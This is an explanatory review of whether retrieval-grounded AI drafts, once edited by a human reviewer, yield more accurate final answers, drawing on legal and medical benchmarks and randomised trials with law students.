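# Human Review of AI Drafts: Does Grounding in Sources Improve the Final Answer?

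## What is a source-grounded draft, and how would we know that it led to a better answer?

Lawyers, benefits advisers, doctors and other professionals now answer some questions by editing a draft written by a large language model. The model generates text from patterns it learned in training, and its wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones. Institutions mostly deal with this by having a person check the draft before anyone relies on it. For instance, New York's courts adopted a policy in March 2026 under which judges may require anyone who files AI-assisted papers to review them carefully and make sure they contain no invented cases (Williams, 2026, *From Process to Evidence*). Software developers often address the problem earlier, by having the system look up documents before the model writes anything.

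A source-grounded draft is one that a model writes from documents retrieved for the question, usually with citations to them. An ungrounded draft comes only from what the model learned in training. The client receives only the version that a professional has edited, so a better draft does not guarantee a better final answer, though it seems natural to expect grounding to help.

### One question, answered with and without sources

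Suppose an adviser in Georgia has a 70-year-old client who receives benefits from SNAP, the US food assistance program. The client drives her own car 65 miles a month to the doctor and the pharmacy. Does this driving affect her benefits?

It does, and the rule is in the Georgia Division of Family and Children Services' *Excess Medical Deduction* (2026), a section of the state's SNAP manual. A household with an eligible member who is disabled or at least 60 can deduct medical costs above $35 a month. At the state's rate of 72.5 cents a mile, her driving comes to $47.13. Because this recurring cost is more than $35 but less than $196, the household qualifies for a standard deduction of $161 a month. For mileage in the household's own car, the agency accepts the client's word.

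The usual way to ground a draft is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection, gives the model the passages it finds, and has the model answer from them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li et al., 2026) breaks the process into stages. Beforehand, developers cut the manual into passages ("chunks") and build an index of them. When the adviser types her question, the system may reword it, since people rarely phrase a question the way a manual phrases the answer. A retriever then scores the chunks against the question. Some retrievers match exact words, others compare embeddings (lists of numbers that put texts of similar meaning close together), and many systems do both. Another step may rerank the best candidates. The system usually then adds the selected passages to the prompt, and the model writes its answer. In newer "agentic"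 systems, the model chooses whether to search, what to search for and when to stop.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, compare this to an open-book exam, with the ungrounded model sitting the closed-book version.

Developers add their own safeguards. Nava's *Building a trustworthy AI chatbot* describes several in the benefits chatbot that the company built for caseworkers. Nava's staff chose the chatbot's source manuals by hand, and they instruct it to answer that it doesn't know when those manuals don't contain the answer. For the quotations under each answer, the model picks out only paragraph numbers, and ordinary software copies the text from the source.

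Then the adviser, or somebody more senior, reads the draft. At Citizens Advice, a British advice charity, supervisors review every draft from an assistant called Caddy before the adviser sees it, according to SCVO's *Building Caddy an AI support tool for advisor teams* (2025). The reviewer accepts the draft, corrects it or throws it away, and the answer goes to the client. In a study, a grader would then compare that answer with the rule.

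Without grounding, the same model answers the adviser's question from its training alone. It may well produce the general rule about age and disability, which is old and widely published. Its answers on the mileage rate and Georgia's $161 are less reliable, because such figures may have changed since the model was trained. The draft also comes with no passage to check, so a careful reviewer has to find the manual herself.

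### What can be wrong with a draft

Suppose the adviser reads in the ungrounded draft that trips to the pharmacy don't count. That is an error of commission, which means wrong information in the text. It is also a hallucination, a statement or reference that the model made up or that its sources do not support. Definitions of hallucination vary, and Magesh and colleagues count any response that contains incorrect information or falsely asserts that a source supports a claim.

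Grounded drafts can contain their own kind of error, the misgrounded claim, which cites a real source that does not support it. The claim may still be true. Suppose the draft tells the adviser that the client must hand in a mileage log, and links to the manual. The link works, and the section lists a medical transportation log among its suggested forms of proof. But according to the same section, the agency accepts the client's statement for mileage, so the source does not support the claim that a log is required.

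An error of omission is harder to see. Imagine a draft that reads: "Yes. Medical driving counts for a client over 60, at 72.5 cents a mile, once the household's medical costs pass $35 a month." All of that is correct, but it leaves out the standard deduction, so an adviser who does the subtraction herself will get $12.13 a month instead of $161. The draft contains no hallucination under the definition Magesh and colleagues use. RAG could easily produce it, because the mileage rule is in a chart of allowable costs, the $161 is under a separate heading, and a retriever might return only the chart.

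Williams argues that reviewers cannot find omissions by reviewing the output, even in principle, because nothing in the text points to what is missing and they would have to redo the work to find it. This holds for a reviewer who reads only the draft, but it seems slightly too strong for grounded drafts, since a reviewer who opens the cited page may come across what the draft left out.

### What the reviewer does with it

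A reviewer's catch rate is the share of wrong drafts that she corrects. Her spoil rate is the share of correct drafts that she makes wrong, for example by changing the correct $161 to $12.13. The corresponding errors of judgement are overreliance, or accepting wrong AI output, and underreliance, or rejecting or ignoring correct output. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish both from trust. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour, so a person can rely on a tool she distrusts.

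Automation bias is one reason people overrely. The EU's AI Act, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, describes it as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. In an older definition by Mosier and colleagues, given in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, it is the use of automated cues as a substitute for looking and thinking. In research on automation bias, a user makes an omission error when she misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and a commission error when she follows a bad instruction. Here the two terms always refer to errors in the draft.

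Both rates are hard to guess without data. In *EduPanel* (2026), a test of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts flagged 44% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of correct outputs. Flagging an output does not change it, so these figures are only a rough guide to catch and spoil rates. The experiment also did not compare grounded with ungrounded output.

### The arithmetic of review

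Let *p* be the share of drafts that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *h* the spoil rate. After review, the wrong answers are the bad drafts that the reviewer missed plus the good ones that she spoiled:

final error rate = *p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*h*

Review lowers the error rate only if *pc* is greater than (1 − *p*)*h*, that is, if repairs outnumber spoils. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) states the same balance in counts. In its example, two AI models each reviewed another model's answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions, of which 786 were right. One reviewer repaired 98 answers and spoiled 122, which left 762 correct. The other repaired 93 and spoiled 66, which left 813. The two reviewers had scored the same on their own, and their catch rates were almost the same, at 46% and 43%. The first was harmful and the second useful because their spoil rates differed, at about 16% and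 8%. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) applies a similar decomposition to models that correct their own answers.

In this formula, grounding can change *p* by making the draft wrong less often. It can also change *c* and *h* by affecting how well the reviewer notices errors. A link to the manual might raise the catch rate by letting her check the mileage rule in a minute, or lower it by reassuring her enough that she never opens the link. Errors that remain after retrieval may also be subtler than errors from memory, and so harder for any reader to catch.

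Some invented figures show what is at stake.

| Invented case | Wrong drafts (*p*) | Catch rate (*c*) | Spoil rate (*h*) | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded | 20% | 50% | 2% | 11.6% |
| Grounded, much better drafts | 10% | 20% | 1% | 8.9% |
| Grounded, somewhat better drafts | 15% | 20% | 1% | 12.85% |
| Grounded, and sources help the reviewer | 15% | 60% | 1% | 6.85% |

In the second row, grounding halves the errors in the drafts, but its lead of ten percentage points shrinks to 2.7 after review because the reviewers check less carefully. In the third row, the grounded drafts are still better than the ungrounded ones, but the final answers are worse. With these catch and spoil rates, grounding improves the final answers only if fewer than about 13.4% of the grounded drafts are wrong. In the last row, the drafts are the same mediocre ones but reviewers are assumed to use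 the sources, and the final answers are the best of the four. Finding out whether grounding improves the final answer therefore requires measuring both the accuracy of the drafts and the performance of the reviewers.

The formula is crude because it treats every answer as right or wrong and uses a single value for *c*, even though a reviewer will catch an invented form far more often than a missing deduction. It still makes the relevant quantities explicit.

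Real values can differ greatly from the invented ones. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles difficult SNAP questions, including one on travel to medical appointments much like the Georgia client's. Some saw a chatbot suggestion beside each question and others saw none. On the 35 questions where the researchers could compare the two, caseworkers answered correctly 18.5% of the time when the suggestion was wrong and 72.9% of the time when it was right. If we treat these results as a catch rate of 18.5% and a spoil rate of 27.1%, the caseworkers would have improved on the chatbot's own answers only if it had been wrong on more than about 59% of the questions. The suggestions still helped the caseworkers a great deal, since those who saw none got 38% right.

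The questions were hard, and the caseworkers chose answers from a list rather than editing prose, so a "spoiled" answer may be one where they never adopted the suggestion. The researchers also asked them not to look anything up. The experiment measured how people respond to right and wrong suggestions, but it did not test citations, so it leaves open whether sources would change that response.

### The experiment that would settle it

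The cleanest test would use the same model, instructions and screen layout throughout, and vary only whether the model retrieves documents before it writes and whether a person reviews the draft. Researchers would randomly assign questions and reviewers to the conditions. They would measure *p* for each kind of draft from the unreviewed drafts, and *c* and *h* by comparing each reviewed draft with its edited version.

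Another condition worth adding would give reviewers the grounded draft with its citations hidden. If those reviewers do as well as the ones who can see the sources, the benefit comes from the better draft and the visible links add nothing. Another way to separate the two effects is to set the error rate directly. Gosciak and colleagues did this by planting right and wrong suggestions so that the simulated chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53% to 100%. Adding real citations to half of such suggestions would isolate the citations' effect on the reader.

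Graders should then score the final answers without knowing how anyone produced them, which is called blind grading. An answer full of links to the manual would reveal how it was produced, so the researchers would have to remove the citations before grading or have separate graders judge them.

They would also need to decide what "better" means, because accuracy, overall grade and time can change independently. Accuracy means whether the client gets the right deduction. An overall grade usually also rewards clarity, organisation and completeness, and a model can write a clear, well-organised answer around a wrong figure. In the Los Angeles experiment, mean accuracy rose from 49% to about 70% with suggestions, while the median time per question hardly changed, at 37 seconds with suggestions and 38 without. Organisations like to track the share of drafts that reviewers accept unchanged, but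 this is a poor measure of any of the three because, as Williams points out, a high acceptance rate may reflect a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer.

Final scores also don't show where a failure began. If the answer omits the $161, the retriever may have missed that passage, or the model may have failed to use it. Tang and colleagues note that a score based only on final correctness doesn't distinguish these cases, though the first calls for a better search and the second for a better model or prompt.

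Much of the available evidence compares commercial products instead. Magesh and colleagues, for example, compared legal research tools that use RAG with GPT-4, a general-purpose model. This comparison can help a law firm choose what to buy, but it is a weak test of grounding because the products may also differ in the underlying model, hidden instructions, document collection and interface. Even among the grounded tools, accuracy varied: Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the queries accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42%. Products also differ in how readily they decline to answer, and a tool that often declines has fewer chances to be wrong. A third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, gave refusals or answers without proper citations on more than 60% of queries. Human reviewers may also trust a familiar legal brand more than a general chatbot and check its drafts less, whatever sources the drafts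 rely on.

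## Does grounding make the draft itself more accurate?

Tests from 2024 suggest that grounding made drafts more accurate, though by less than vendors advertised. Its effect in 2026 systems is less clear, because most general models now search the web too and the main medical comparisons contradict each other. All the results below come from unedited output, so they help estimate *p*, the share of drafts that are wrong, but don't show how well people then correct those drafts.

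### Legal research tools

In the spring of 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested three legal research tools. At the time, LexisNexis was promising "hallucination-free" linked citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive had said that retrieval reduced hallucinations to nearly zero. The researchers publicly registered their 202 questions before running any, so that they could not choose questions to suit the results. Some were practice questions for the bar exam. Others had answers that depended on the state or the year, contained a false premise, or asked for a simple fact such as who wrote an opinion. GPT-4 answered the same questions without access to any documents, so its answers were ungrounded drafts.

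The researchers graded every answer by hand, first for correctness. Any false statement made an answer incorrect, but an accurate answer to only part of the question counted as correct. They then checked whether the citations in the correct answers supported the claims, and called an answer misgrounded if they did not. Both incorrect and misgrounded answers counted as hallucinations. For example, an answer that rightly says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites a case about police questioning would be a hallucination. Answers whose key claims had no citation counted only as incomplete, as did refusals. A fourth person, who had not seen the original labels, graded a sample of 48 answers and agreed with 85% of the labels.

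By this standard, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. GPT-4 hallucinated more often than all three.

Part of that advantage came from declining to answer, most of all for Ask Practical Law AI, which answered only 19% of the questions accurately and gave roughly as many hallucinated answers. When the researchers counted only direct answers, those from Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, so this is the closest the study comes to comparing the same model with and without documents. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and longer answers have more room for errors. The researchers also told GPT-4 not to hedge unless it had to, which may have led it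 to guess.

A year later, the difference in accuracy had disappeared, at least among the products tested in Vals AI's *VLAIR* (October 2025), a legal research benchmark. Law firms supplied about 200 questions with reference answers, and lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing which product had written them. Three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) averaged 80% for accuracy, as did ChatGPT. The specialist tools scored higher for citing relevant and valid law, averaging 76% to ChatGPT's 70%, according to Legal Tech Monitor.

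ChatGPT searched the web by default, so both it and the legal tools wrote drafts grounded in sources. The benchmark therefore compared the open web with specialist legal collections, and the tie doesn't show that grounding no longer helps. ChatGPT had better sources on questions that needed the latest information, probably because legal tools often search only their own databases.

Vals AI also let vendors withdraw before publication, which may make the field look better than it is. Legal Tech Monitor reports that vLex withdrew and that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis never entered. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that those two companies released newer assistants, CoCounsel and Protégé, in 2025. Neither test covers them, so the 17% and 33% figures are best read as results for the companies' earlier products.

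### Why the medical studies disagree

In June 2026, Vishwanath and colleagues published *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* in *Nature Medicine*. According to Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist*, they compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with two products for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions, Gemini scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. The gap was wider on HealthBench, a set of open-ended health conversations, where GPT scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6%. The general models also did better on 100 questions from real physician queries.

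In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) found the opposite, using a benchmark that they have since updated with 2026 systems. Physicians adapted its 100 core cases from real requests that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. Across these cases, the researchers listed 4,249 tests, drugs, referrals and other actions that a doctor might plausibly take, and three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. A system makes an error of omission if it leaves out an action scored 7 or more, and an error of commission if it recommends one scored 3 or less. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated the potential harm as severe.

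An AI grader matched each system's written plan against the list. It agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. Individual systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and the four clinical RAG tools had the lowest rates. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

A clinical tool also came first in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026). Physicians compared pairs of answers to questions that other doctors had asked OpenEvidence, without knowing which system wrote each answer. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's wins exceeded its losses by 25 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5 lost most often. These results show which answers physicians preferred, but not how often each system was wrong, because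 both answers in a pair could be right or both could be wrong.

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | General models | Clinical RAG tools | OpenEvidence |
| Tasks | Exam questions, HealthBench, 100 real queries | 100 consultation cases and 1,000 variants | 620 OpenEvidence queries, 187 HealthBench questions |
| Grading | Three AI models for the benchmarks; 12 physicians for the real queries | AI grader using physicians' ratings of each action | 149 physicians choosing between two answers in their own specialty |
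| Prompts | Unclear | No added prompt, or a request for a complete plan in 200 or 500 words | The question, with little added instruction |
| Could the general models search? | Unclear | No search tool described | Yes |

The choice of questions explains some of the conflict. MedQA's questions and answers have been public for years, and peer reviewers of the *Nature Medicine* paper objected that general models had trained on such material. Even without that problem, an exam on settled medical knowledge suits a model working from memory, since there is less to look up. On real queries, each kind of system won on questions from its own users. Feng and colleagues point out that the *Nature Medicine* team took its queries from an organisation's ChatGPT service, while Feng's team took its queries from OpenEvidence.

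The HealthBench results don't fit this explanation, though. In the *Nature Medicine* study, OpenEvidence trailed GPT by 25 points on HealthBench. When Feng and colleagues showed physicians answers to HealthBench questions, the physicians still preferred OpenEvidence on accuracy, by a smaller margin of 14 points. The *Nature Medicine* study used a panel of AI models as graders, but that alone probably doesn't account for the reversal. Feng's team also had three AI models judge the pairs that the doctors saw, and the models generally agreed with the doctors about which system was best, although GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers and the AI rankings often differed from the doctors' lower down. The reversal might come from scoring answers one at a time against a checklist instead of comparing them in pairs.

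How researchers access a product may also affect its scores. Wu and colleagues tested some clinical products both by hand and through an API (which lets software query the product directly), and the scores by hand were always lower. OpenEvidence says it refused to give the *Nature Medicine* team an API. If the team tested it by hand for that reason, they may have understated its performance. Feng's team used the API.

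Prompts also affect the scores. When Wu's team asked for a complete plan, the general models improved and the clinical tools got worse, likely because the clinical tools already come with carefully tailored instructions. Some of their lead therefore comes from good prompt writing rather than retrieval. Prompt writing is unlikely to explain all of it, since the clinical tools as a group beat the four best general models under every prompt.

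Commercial interests also complicate the dispute. OpenEvidence ran the survey for Feng's study and paid the physicians who took part. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the survey. The company has demanded that *Nature Medicine* retract the other paper, alleging an undisclosed conflict of interest. Spichak quotes Eric Oermann, one of that paper's authors, as standing by the study and its disclosures.

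Of the three, the NOHARM result seems the most useful for someone editing drafts. NOHARM counts serious errors and penalises omissions, and Wu and colleagues keep 70% of the cases private so that developers can't train on them. It may also come closest to comparing grounded with ungrounded drafts, because they describe no search tool for the general models, and a model accessed through an API normally has none unless a developer adds one. But the clinical tools differ from the general models in much more than retrieval.

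Older studies comparing models with and without retrieval do favour grounding. Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026) review several of these in *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, including one on eye disease and one on preparing patients for surgery. They report that retrieval consistently reduced hallucinations and improved factual correctness.

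### How a grounded draft goes wrong

A retriever can return something even when the collection contains no answer. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. It returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real but obscure case that another judge had decided, perhaps because both names include "Luther". Sometimes the collection is too small. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI searches articles by the company's in-house lawyers rather than cases and statutes, which helps explain why it so often failed to give a complete answer.

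A passage can also be relevant but out of date. In one answer, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court has overturned, but which describes *Casey* as the law stood at the time. A reviewer who checked only that the case existed and was still good law would have passed the answer. Searching by similarity doesn't solve this, because an old rule and its replacement often use nearly the same words. The Georgia adviser would have the same problem if the system retrieved last year's mileage rate.

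On the open web, the quality of sources varies much more. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rated 3,996 sources that eight language models, three AI search tools and Google supplied for 100 queries, from shopping to fact-checking. Each source received a score from 1 to 5 on eight measures, including relevance, factual accuracy, freshness and whether the page has an identifiable author. GPT-5's sources scored highest overall and on six of the eight measures. Perplexity's Sonar Pro scored lowest on neutrality, at 3.62 compared with GPT-5's 4.55. The search tool Tavily had the lowest overall score.

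The same researchers also paired DeepSeek models with different search tools. A model without extended reasoning but with a good search tool outperformed a reasoning model with a worse one. This suggests that better retrieval can sometimes make up for weaker reasoning, although professionals' questions may need more of both than shopping queries do.

An AI model gave most of the SourceBench ratings, after calibration on 45 pages that people had graded. Its freshness scores differed from the human scores by 0.91 points on average, the largest error on any measure, so the benchmark is weakest at detecting outdated pages. One SourceBench author works for Gensee, whose search tool came third.

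The model may misread a document even when it has the right one. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court had decided. In another answer, the tool said a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life, when the court was only describing an announcement by the company that ran the game. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as if it were in force, and cited the decision in which the state's supreme court had struck it down. In all three cases the link leads to a real document about the right subject, so to find the error a reviewer has to read far enough to see who is speaking and what the court finally decided.

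How often this happens depends on the model as well as the search. Lozano and colleagues built a system that searched PubMed, a database of medical research, and ran it with three older models. Headache specialists graded the summaries blind and took off a point for each flaw. Claude Sonnet scored 9.12 out of 10 for correctness, almost the same as human specialists' summaries (9.14), while GPT-4o scored 8.16. The system read only abstracts, so its summaries could miss details that appear only in the full article.

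The natural measure of misgrounding is a citation-support rate, the share of citations whose source supports the claim beside it, but none of these studies reports a current one. Magesh and colleagues combine misgrounded and false answers in a single hallucination rate. Vals AI grades the relevance and strength of an answer's sources together, so a score of 76% does not mean that 76% of the citations support their claims. Jin and colleagues judge the cited page without checking it against the answer, and Wu and colleagues did not evaluate citations. A buyer can therefore find out roughly how good a product's sources are, but not how often they support what it writes.

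Finally, a draft can leave out something necessary. In the NOHARM benchmark, omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors. The true share may be somewhat lower, because the AI grader often marked an action as missing when the plan only implied it. Many of the omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a system might not treat as part of the question. Still, nearly all systems were worse at covering necessary actions than at avoiding harmful ones.

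The legal hallucination rates barely reflect this problem, because Magesh and colleagues counted a partial answer as correct. Their method favours short answers, which contain fewer statements that could be false. Feng's physicians tended to favour longer ones. Every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two, and GPT-5.5, which came last, wrote the shorter answer 83% of the time. The same short draft could therefore do well in one study and badly in the other.

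### When general models search too

In 2024, when a legal tool was compared with GPT-4, only the legal tool looked things up. By July 2025, ChatGPT was searching by default in the Vals AI tests, and in June 2026 Feng and colleagues turned on web search for all three general models they tested. Jin and colleagues describe search as standard in most popular assistants. A professional who starts from a general assistant today is therefore often editing a source-grounded draft already, and choosing between products now largely means choosing which collection is searched and how.

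Specialist products do seem to have better sources. They had a six-point lead in law, and OpenEvidence's largest margin, 39 points, was on source quality. Most of the physicians in that comparison rated the sources without seeing the citations, but the group who did see them gave broadly similar ratings. But better sources have not reliably come with more accurate answers. In law the two kinds of product tied on accuracy, and in medicine the studies disagree.

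Some drafts are still ungrounded. Many developers call a model through an API without giving it a search tool, and when searching is left up to the model, it may not search. A draft can also mix grounded and ungrounded writing. ChatGPT could not find the documents it needed for eight of the Vals AI questions. In some of these cases, it reported that a judgment or law was missing and then answered from memory, which sometimes earned partial credit. A reviewer of a mixed draft has to check which sentences came from a source.

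## What happened when people used grounded and ungrounded tools on the same tasks?

A trial with law students in October 2024 appears to be the only published one that randomly assigned people to a grounded or an ungrounded AI tool and graded the work they handed in. Students with the grounded tool submitted fewer invented facts and cases, but students with the ungrounded tool saw their overall grades improve more. Neither tool reliably made the work more accurate.

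This trial is the most direct evidence available on whether grounding improves the final answer, because it measures what people produce with a tool's help. But it tests the question only partly, because the students had access to a tool for a whole assignment instead of being given a finished draft to edit, and the two tools differed in much more than grounding. A similar trial with doctors ended in December 2025, but its investigators do not appear to have published any results.

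### The baseline: law students with GPT-4

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) describes an earlier trial that measured how much an ungrounded model helped with similar work. In the summer of 2023, 60 law students at the University of Minnesota did four drafting tasks typical of a junior lawyer's job: a complaint (the document that starts a lawsuit), a contract, a section of an employee handbook and a memo to a client. Each student used GPT-4 on two of the tasks and worked without AI on the other two, according to The Hindu. The students had several hours of training with GPT-4 beforehand, and the researchers graded the work blind.

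GPT-4 made the students faster but barely improved their work. On a 4.0 grading scale, the average grade rose by 0.17 for the complaint, 0.24 for the contract and 0.07 for the handbook section, and fell by 0.07 for the memo. Only the gain on the contract was statistically significant, and it was smaller than the difference between a B and a B-plus. The students took 12% to 32% less time, depending on the task. On the tasks where GPT-4 helped most, the weaker students gained the most.

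Choi and colleagues expected later tools to do more, partly because lawyers were starting to get specialised products that outperformed GPT-4 on legal tasks. Schwarcz then tested one of those products with a larger team.

### Vincent AI against o1-preview

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) compared two newer kinds of AI tool with each other and with working without AI. Vincent AI, from the legal publisher vLex, uses RAG to draw on a library of legal materials. OpenAI's o1-preview is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. It had no legal database to search, so its drafts were ungrounded unless a student gave it a document.

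The participants were 127 upper-level students at the Minnesota and Michigan law schools, all trained to use the tools. At least one researcher and a practising lawyer designed each of the six assignments to resemble the work of a first- or second-year associate. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* lists the assignments: an email to a client, a legal memo for a partner, a written analysis of a complaint, a motion to consolidate (a request that a court combine cases), a persuasive letter about whether a non-compete clause was enforceable, and a nondisclosure agreement.

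A computer sorted the students into three groups, and the tools rotated among the groups with each assignment. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), the first group did assignment 1 without AI, assignment 2 with Vincent and assignment 3 with o1-preview, then repeated the cycle. Every student therefore did two assignments under each condition, and each assignment had roughly 42 students per condition.

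With this rotation, an unusually strong group would raise all three conditions' averages across the six assignments about equally. Differences between groups can distort the results for a single assignment more, because each condition has a different group of students. If one group happened to write better letters, its tool would look better on the letter.

Under the trial plan, law professors scored each piece of work from 1 to 7 on accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism, using detailed rubrics. The overall grade was the unweighted average of the five scores. Grading was blind, although graders may sometimes have guessed that a student had used AI, because AI-assisted work was noticeably more polished. Students reported their own times.

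The researchers registered the trial in December 2024, about six weeks after it ended, so the registration cannot show that they chose these measures before they had the data. Two law firms and the two law schools paid for the study. OpenAI and vLex provided free access to their tools but no money.

The published versions of *AI-Powered Lawyering* report different productivity gains. The first working paper, from March 2025, gave 38% to 115% for Vincent and 34% to 140% for o1-preview. The 2026 journal article gives a single range for both tools, 50% to 130%, on five of the six assignments. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025) had already made that change in a revised working paper. The number of students may also have changed, from 127 in reports on the first version to 137 in the journal article, according to Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* Clio now sells Vincent, and no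 independent source confirms the figure of 137, but a different sample could explain the new range.

The main conclusions stayed the same. Both tools improved the quality of the work, o1-preview deepened the analysis, and Vincent did not add hallucinations. The detailed results below come from Law360 and LawNext reports on the first working paper.

| Assignment | Overall quality with Vincent AI | Overall quality with o1-preview |
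|---|---|---|
| Client email | Better | No significant gain |
| Legal memo | Better | Better |
| Analysis of a complaint | Better | Better |
| Motion to consolidate | Better | Better |
| Persuasive letter | No significant gain | Better |
| Nondisclosure agreement | No significant gain | No significant gain |

Each tool improved four of the six assignments. Where Vincent helped, it raised the overall grade by 8% to 15%, and where o1-preview helped, it did so by 10% to 28%. The gains look different when broken down by criterion:

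| Measure | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Little change on most assignments, worse on one | Better on the complaint analysis only |
| Analysis | No general gain | Better on three assignments |
| Organisation, clarity and professionalism | Better on several assignments | Better on several assignments |
| Hallucinations in submitted work | 3 | 11 |
| Time | 14% to 37% less on five assignments | 12% to 28% less on five assignments |

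Students working without AI submitted four hallucinations. Law360 describes the hallucinations as made-up facts. Those from o1-preview included "entirely fabricated" cases, according to a passage from the working paper quoted in Johnston's *Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG)*.

The productivity figures are much larger than the others, but they are weak evidence about quality. The researchers defined productivity as the overall grade divided by the minutes spent, so a student can raise it by finishing sooner. The figures are also larger than the separate gains in grade and time would suggest. Even if o1-preview's largest grade gain (28%) and largest time saving (28%) had come on the same assignment, dividing the average grade by the average time would give an increase of 78%, not 140%. The researchers probably calculated each student's ratio before averaging, which gives a lot of weight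 to anyone who finished very quickly.

The students' impressions didn't match the results. They thought o1-preview was better for speed and Vincent was better for quality, but o1-preview produced the larger gains in quality and Vincent saved the most time. Perhaps the citations made Vincent's work seem more reliable.

### Why fewer inventions did not bring higher grades

The tool with fewer hallucinations had the smaller effect on grades, but hallucinations were too rare to affect the average much. If every student finished, each condition produced 254 pieces of work. If each of o1-preview's 11 hallucinations was in a different piece and lowered that piece's accuracy score by three of the seven points, the average accuracy score would fall by 0.13 points. Accuracy is a fifth of the overall grade, so the average grade would fall by less than 0.03 points.

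The grading scheme also bases three-fifths of the grade on organisation, clarity and professionalism, which have little to do with sources. Suppose a hypothetical student would score 4 on every criterion without AI. If a tool raised those three scores to 5 and changed nothing else, the overall grade would rise to 4.6, a gain of 15%. If the tool also lowered the accuracy score to 3, the grade would still be 10% higher than without AI. Vincent's results resemble this example, since its gains were mostly in presentation.

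The researchers saw the same thing when they reread the work knowing which tool each student had used. vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025) quotes them as saying that AI users generally produced more concise sentences, smoother paragraphs and fewer typos. This second reading is weaker evidence than the blind grades because the readers knew what to expect. It still suggests that both tools improved the writing, which a model can do without looking anything up.

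Much of o1-preview's lead came from better analysis. A reasoning model is well suited to working out how a rule applies to awkward facts, or which argument to put first. The persuasive letter depended heavily on that kind of work, and o1-preview improved it while Vincent did not. According to the working paper, Vincent did best "when the assignment presented a narrower issue clearly outlined in the prompt". This makes sense because Vincent begins with a search, and a narrow question gives it something definite to look for.

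An answer with no made-up content can still be wrong, like the draft that left out the Georgia client's $161 deduction. Errors like this may explain why Vincent's accuracy scores were no better despite its low hallucination count, although the published results do not break down the errors in enough detail to check.

Which result matters more depends on the consequences of an error. An invented case carries a far heavier penalty in court than it did in the trial's grading. Clio reports that sanctions for misuse of AI reached $145,000 in the first quarter of 2026, including a single penalty of $109,700 against a lawyer in Oregon. A firm worried about that risk could reasonably prefer a tool that fabricates less, even if its work is slightly duller. For a team that answers routine questions from the public, the accuracy scores probably matter most, and neither tool had a clear advantage on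 those.

J.J. Prescott, one of the researchers, gives a more favourable summary in an interview with Needham (2025), in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*: "by and large you're not any worse off using AI as a tool." This fairly describes the average grades, but it fits less well with the drop in accuracy among Vincent users on one assignment, or with the cases o1-preview fabricated.

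### How much of the difference came from grounding?

The trial cannot isolate the effect of grounding because the two tools also differed in their models, prompts and interfaces. Vincent used GPT-4o, a general model without o1-preview's extended reasoning. It also supplied ready-made prompts suited to the task and the student's uploaded documents, whereas students using o1-preview wrote their own.

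The trial tested the less capable model only with retrieval and the more capable one only without it. Vincent's weaker model probably lowered its overall grades, so grounding may have helped more than the results suggest. But Vincent's prompts may also have produced some of the gains that appear to come from grounding.

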